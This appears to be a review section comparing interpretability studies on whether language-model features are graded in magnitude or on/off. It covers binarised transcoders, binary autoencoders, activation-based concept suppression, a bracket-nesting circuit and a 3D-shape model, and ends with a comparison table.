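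Different activation levels of a single neuron can correspond to different categories rather than to degrees of one property. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) grouped neuron activations by the category of the input text, such as the topic of a news article, in Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and two versions of BERT, an older language model. For each category, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly to a category, the curves for different categories overlapped little.

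For one Llama neuron, texts near the centre of the science and technology curve were about microprocessors. Texts near the upper edge mixed technology with business, including subscription plans and a stock exchange, and texts near the lower edge touched on sport and world affairs. A higher activation therefore indicated a different subject rather than a more technological text.

Superposition alone could produce this pattern. Each neuron's value is a sum of contributions from all active features, and sums of many small contributions tend to follow a bell curve whether the features are graded or on/off. A different topic activates different features, which moves the centre of the curve. The separate ranges therefore provide little evidence about whether the features are graded, but they are useful for controlling a model. Suppressing a neuron only within one category's range reduced the damage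 to other categories by up to 25 percentage points compared with switching the neuron off.

### Forcing latents to be on or off

Binarisation is a more direct test because it removes all information about activation strength from the latents. Quirke and colleagues mainly tested it on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a model component's output from its input. Their transcoders also have a linear shortcut from input to output. At each token, they set the k most active latents to 1 and the rest to 0, so an active latent always adds the same vector to the prediction.

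Another language model, Llama 3.1, scored how interpretable the latents were. It wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 examples, then used the explanation to distinguish 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 random texts that did not. In a second test, called fuzzing, it judged whether a highlighted token activated the latent. Both tests used the F1 score, which penalises misses and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. The examples covered each latent's whole activation range, so a continuous latent scored lower if its explanation fitted only the strong activations.

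On SmolLM2-135M, binary latents matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and k tested. But the binary transcoders approximated the original component less accurately, and inserting them into the model raised its prediction loss more.

Binarisation also produced some latents that fired extremely often. At one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. These frequent latents tended to be hard to interpret. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires, continuous latents scored slightly higher on interpretability. This weighting makes the score describe a typical activation rather than a typical latent.

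This reversal did not occur in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where k was 32:

| Test | Weighting | Binary F1 | Continuous F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | All latents equal | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Whole texts | All latents equal | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing | By frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Whole texts | By frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The figures come from a single training run, so they do not establish that binarisation works better in larger models. But they do weaken Quirke and colleagues' suggestion, based on the smaller model, that polysemanticity (a unit's tendency to respond to unrelated things) may be impossible to remove. In that model, polysemanticity reappeared in the frequent latents after binarisation removed weak activations.

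They hypothesize that these frequent latents hold the information that weak activations used to carry. This is plausible because frequent latents can store it efficiently. An on/off latent that fires on one token in 1,000 conveys about 0.011 bits per token, while one that fires on half of all tokens conveys a full bit, about as much as 88 of the rarer latents combined. Frequent latents could also be hard to interpret even if they held useful information. If several latents recorded a strength as binary digits, the latent for the last digit would fire for many unrelated strengths, so the inputs that activated it would have little in common.

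A further experiment suggests that uninterpretable latents contribute to the model's performance. Quirke and colleagues divided the latents of one binary transcoder into groups by interpretability, with roughly equal numbers of activations in each group. They removed one group at a time and measured the loss. Two groups of highly interpretable latents had a larger effect, but nearly all the other groups had similar effects. If the less interpretable latents contained only noise, removing them should have increased the loss less.

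Simple classifiers that can use only a few latents also scored higher with binary latents than with continuous ones at three of the four layers tested, for example 66.9 against 60.3 at layer 9. At layer 0, binary latents scored lower, 64.5 against 69.4. However, these classifiers detect whether a text contains a concept, so losing information about degree does not lower a latent's score.

The interpretability scores have a similar limitation, because they measure how well an explanation accounts for when a latent is active. They can also be too high. One binary latent received perfect scores for the explanation that it responds to the word "search" and its variants, even though it did not fire on several occurrences of those words. The random comparison texts rarely contained such cases.

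### An autoencoder trained to use few bits

Very frequent latents are not an inevitable result of binarisation. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, avoided them with a different training method. Their encoder outputs 1 for each readout that is at least 0 and 0 for each negative one. It has no fixed limit on the number of active latents. Instead, the loss includes a penalty based on entropy, a measure of information. A latent that fires on a fraction p of the inputs in a training batch adds

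p log₂(1/p)

to this penalty. A latent that fires half the time costs 0.5, about 50 times as much as one that fires on one input in 1,000. A second penalty discourages latents from firing together, since correlated latents would record the same information twice.

Cho and colleagues report that their autoencoder has no very frequent latents and yields more interpretable latents than the other autoencoders they compared. This weakens the argument that an on/off code must have frequent latents. The comparison with Quirke and colleagues is indirect, though, because the two studies used different models, loss functions and measures of interpretability.

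Cho and colleagues tested the autoencoder's information estimates on synthetic data built from r perpendicular directions, each switched on or off at random. This data contains r bits of information, and the autoencoder estimated that correctly for a range of values of r. Because the test used only on/off features, it could not reveal a problem with graded features.

They acknowledge that rounding loses information and propose more-bit decoding, which combines several binary latents into one real number before reconstructing the activation. This loses less information, but the autoencoder no longer breaks the activation into such small, separate units. An on/off code can thus preserve a strength by using several latents together, as the information reading of weak activations predicts. The need for extra bits does not show that the model's own features are graded, because those bits could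 also correct errors in the learned directions.

### Using activation levels to remove a concept

If a latent's magnitude carries information, an intervention that uses the magnitude should be more precise than one that switches the latent off. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five datasets with labelled concepts such as parts of speech, emotions and news topics.

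They first measured how much a unit's activations differ between concepts. For n concepts, let P_c be the distribution of the unit's activations on inputs with concept c, P̄ the average of these distributions and H their entropy. The separability score is

D = √{[H(P̄) − average of H(P_c)] / log₂ n}

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Averaged over all units, it ranged across the datasets from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemma's neurons and from 0.45 to 0.71 for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents.

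Part of this increase may come from when latents are active rather than how strongly. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept, so an on/off latent can score 1. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, the average score rose from 0.41 for neurons to 0.62 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. That rise would occur if 36% of the latents responded to only one category and the rest had the same average score as the neurons.

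Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to make the model lose one concept without affecting the others. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), replaces a latent's value x with

[1 − π(x)] x

where π(x) is the estimated probability that x came from an input with the target concept, given that all concepts are equally common. If 75% of activations near a certain value come from the target concept, APP reduces that value to a quarter. It leaves values unchanged if they lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the latent's mean for the concept.

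The table compares APP with two other methods on part-of-speech labels in Gemma, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, of which 93 are active on average. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so a smaller rise is better.

| Method | Change to a latent | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
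|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | Sets it to 0 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| AURA | Multiplies it by a fixed factor | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| APP | Multiplies it by a factor that depends on its value | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Full masking was sometimes as selective as APP. On news topics with the same autoencoder, both scored 0.60, but full masking raised perplexity by 4.76, while APP raised it by 0.23. Across all the autoencoders tested on Gemma, full masking was the least selective method in 36 of 40 comparisons, which included both accuracy and the model's confidence.

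These results show that partial suppression is better than full masking, but perhaps not because magnitudes carry information. AURA uses activation levels to choose its factors, but then scales each latent by a fixed factor, whatever its current value. AURA was the most selective method by accuracy in 14 of 25 comparisons, counting both neurons and latents, and APP was the most selective by confidence, also in 14 of 25. Much of the advantage over full masking therefore seems to come from making a smaller change.

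The best evidence that using a latent's current value helps is that APP raised perplexity least in all 25 comparisons on Gemma. But this could be partly because APP made gentler changes overall. In a stricter comparison, both methods would suppress latents by the same amount on average, and only one would use the latent's current value.

Separability also predicted how well suppression worked. Across models and datasets, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with the average selectivity of the partial methods and at 0.66 with that of full masking.

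A latent's activation level can identify a concept without measuring how much of it is present. For example, if a latent activates near 2 for sport and near 5 for business, the two levels act as labels, much as relative magnitudes encode order in toy transformers.

### Why identifying features may require graded magnitudes

Features may be harder to identify if they are on/off. Peng and colleagues assume that magnitudes are non-negative and that at most K features are active at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other comparably efficient set of features can describe the activations exactly. One condition is that the magnitudes vary enough that, for every group of K features, their combinations of magnitudes don't fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces.

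On/off features fail this condition whenever K is at least 2, because a group of K active features has only one possible combination of magnitudes, with every magnitude equal to 1. For K = 2, an autoencoder could give each pair of features its own latent and describe every pair with one active latent instead of two. This does not work with graded magnitudes, because (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) give activation vectors in different directions, and a single latent cannot reproduce both. Any finite number of levels also fails the condition, although more levels would require more of these combined latents.

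The theory predicts that autoencoders of different sizes should share many latents. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had close matches in all five larger ones. When they compared activations instead of directions and required a correlation of at least 0.7, the shares were 60% and 66% for the two embedding models.

These matches support the idea that autoencoders find stable features, but they do not test whether the features are graded. Two latents that are active on the same rare inputs would have a correlation of about 0.75, enough to count as a match, even if their strengths on those inputs were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a further test on hierarchies of concepts, such as places and species, Peng and colleagues applied a cut-off to each latent and compared the result with yes/no labels. So although the theory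 relies on varying magnitudes, its tests mostly concern when features are active.

### A graded count inside a language model

The clearest evidence that a language model uses a graded value comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be 0, leaving about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. With so few connections left, researchers can trace individual computations without an autoencoder.

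One computation decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It has three steps:

1. A detector is active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the preceding text and writes the result to a single activation. Its magnitude represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second attention head applies a soft threshold to this magnitude. It produces a signal for two closing brackets only if the magnitude is large enough.

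Averaging turns an on/off property into a graded one, as the informal notes that preceded the Hänni paper suggested. The property then becomes nearly on/off again. Averaging makes the magnitude depend on the length of the text as well as the nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold at 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one.

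Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model. As nested lists became longer, the magnitude fell and the model began to predict a single closing bracket. They could also cause the opposite error by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long nested lists also led ordinary transformers of similar ability to predict a single closing bracket, which suggests that the mechanism does not depend on the sparse weights.

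This experiment is close to the ideal test, which would change a single magnitude from one non-zero value to another. Lengthening a list changes more than one activation, but the errors closely followed the magnitude that the circuit predicts. The experiment shows that the model uses the graded value, but it does not show that the model distinguishes many levels, because the output is only a choice between two options.

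Gao and colleagues conclude more generally that their features are "not all binarizable", so a full explanation of some features must cover their magnitudes as well as when they are active. Other parts of the same models look discrete. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, one neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and its sign is enough to choose the right closing mark.

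They also used this kind of feature to change the behaviour of an ordinary dense transformer. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate activations between the two. They then translated a change to the quote-type feature and added it to the dense model at strengths between 0 and 1, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

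In such experiments, a steep rise in probability can look like an on/off switch even when the underlying effect is graded. Models compute a score for each token and convert the scores into probabilities. With two competing tokens, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, so a steady rise in the score difference from −4 to 4 moves it from 2% to 98%, with most of the change in the middle. Measuring the score difference directly avoids this problem. Activation plateaus can still flatten the response to small changes, so a test has to cover a wide range of strengths.

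### Near-discrete features in a model of 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of features on a much larger scale, but in Dora-VAE, which encodes and reconstructs 3D shapes, rather than in a language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on encodings of 53,000 objects. Many latents represented position, and each of these tended to be active in certain stripes along an axis, so the model represented position by which latents were active. Because position is continuous, three graded features, one per axis, would have been enough to represent it.

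For each object, Miao and colleagues chose 16 latents and removed each one in steps of 5%, which gave 848,000 response curves. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, rose rapidly over a short interval and then levelled off. The pattern was clearest for latents with a large effect on the reconstruction. Parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere, without moving through the space between. When the researchers replaced one position latent with another at the same strength, the shapes moved to the second latent's region and kept their form.

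The slow start of these curves is weak evidence for discrete states, because the researchers measured squared error. If removing a fraction t of a latent changed the output in proportion to t, the squared error would grow as t², so it would start slowly, reach half its final value at t = 0.71 and be steepest at the end. The levelling off is more informative, because a proportional response would not produce it. For latents with large effects, the error also reached half its final value at around t = 0.5, earlier than it would if the response were proportional.

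The discreteness could still arise after the latent, in the model's decoder. The decoder determines which points in space the object occupies, and this yes/no output has a natural upper and lower limit. A graded feature could therefore produce an S-shaped curve if the decoder applied a threshold to it, much as a graded nesting depth leads to a choice between one bracket and two. Miao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether text and image models behave the same way.

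### How the studies compare

| Study | Measurement | Reading it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues | Interpretability and loss with latents forced to 0 or 1 | Mixed: clearer latents, but lost information | The frequency-weighted result differs between two model sizes |
| Cho and colleagues | Interpretable and very frequent latents in an entropy-trained binary autoencoder | On/off, with extra bits to limit the loss of information | The check on synthetic data used only on/off features |
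| Haider and colleagues | Neuron activations for different categories of text | Neither | On/off features in superposition could produce the same ranges |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Separability of concepts and effects of partial suppression | Magnitudes carry information, though not necessarily about degree | Fixed scaling removes concepts about as selectively |
| Peng and colleagues | Matching latents across autoencoders | Neither, although the theory needs varying magnitudes | Latents can match without agreeing on strength |
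| Gao and colleagues | Bracket errors as the magnitude for nesting depth changes | Graded value, followed by an on/off decision | One quantity in small models of Python code |
| Miao and colleagues | Reconstruction error during gradual removal of latents | On/off | Not a language model, and the decoder may cause the sharp transitions |
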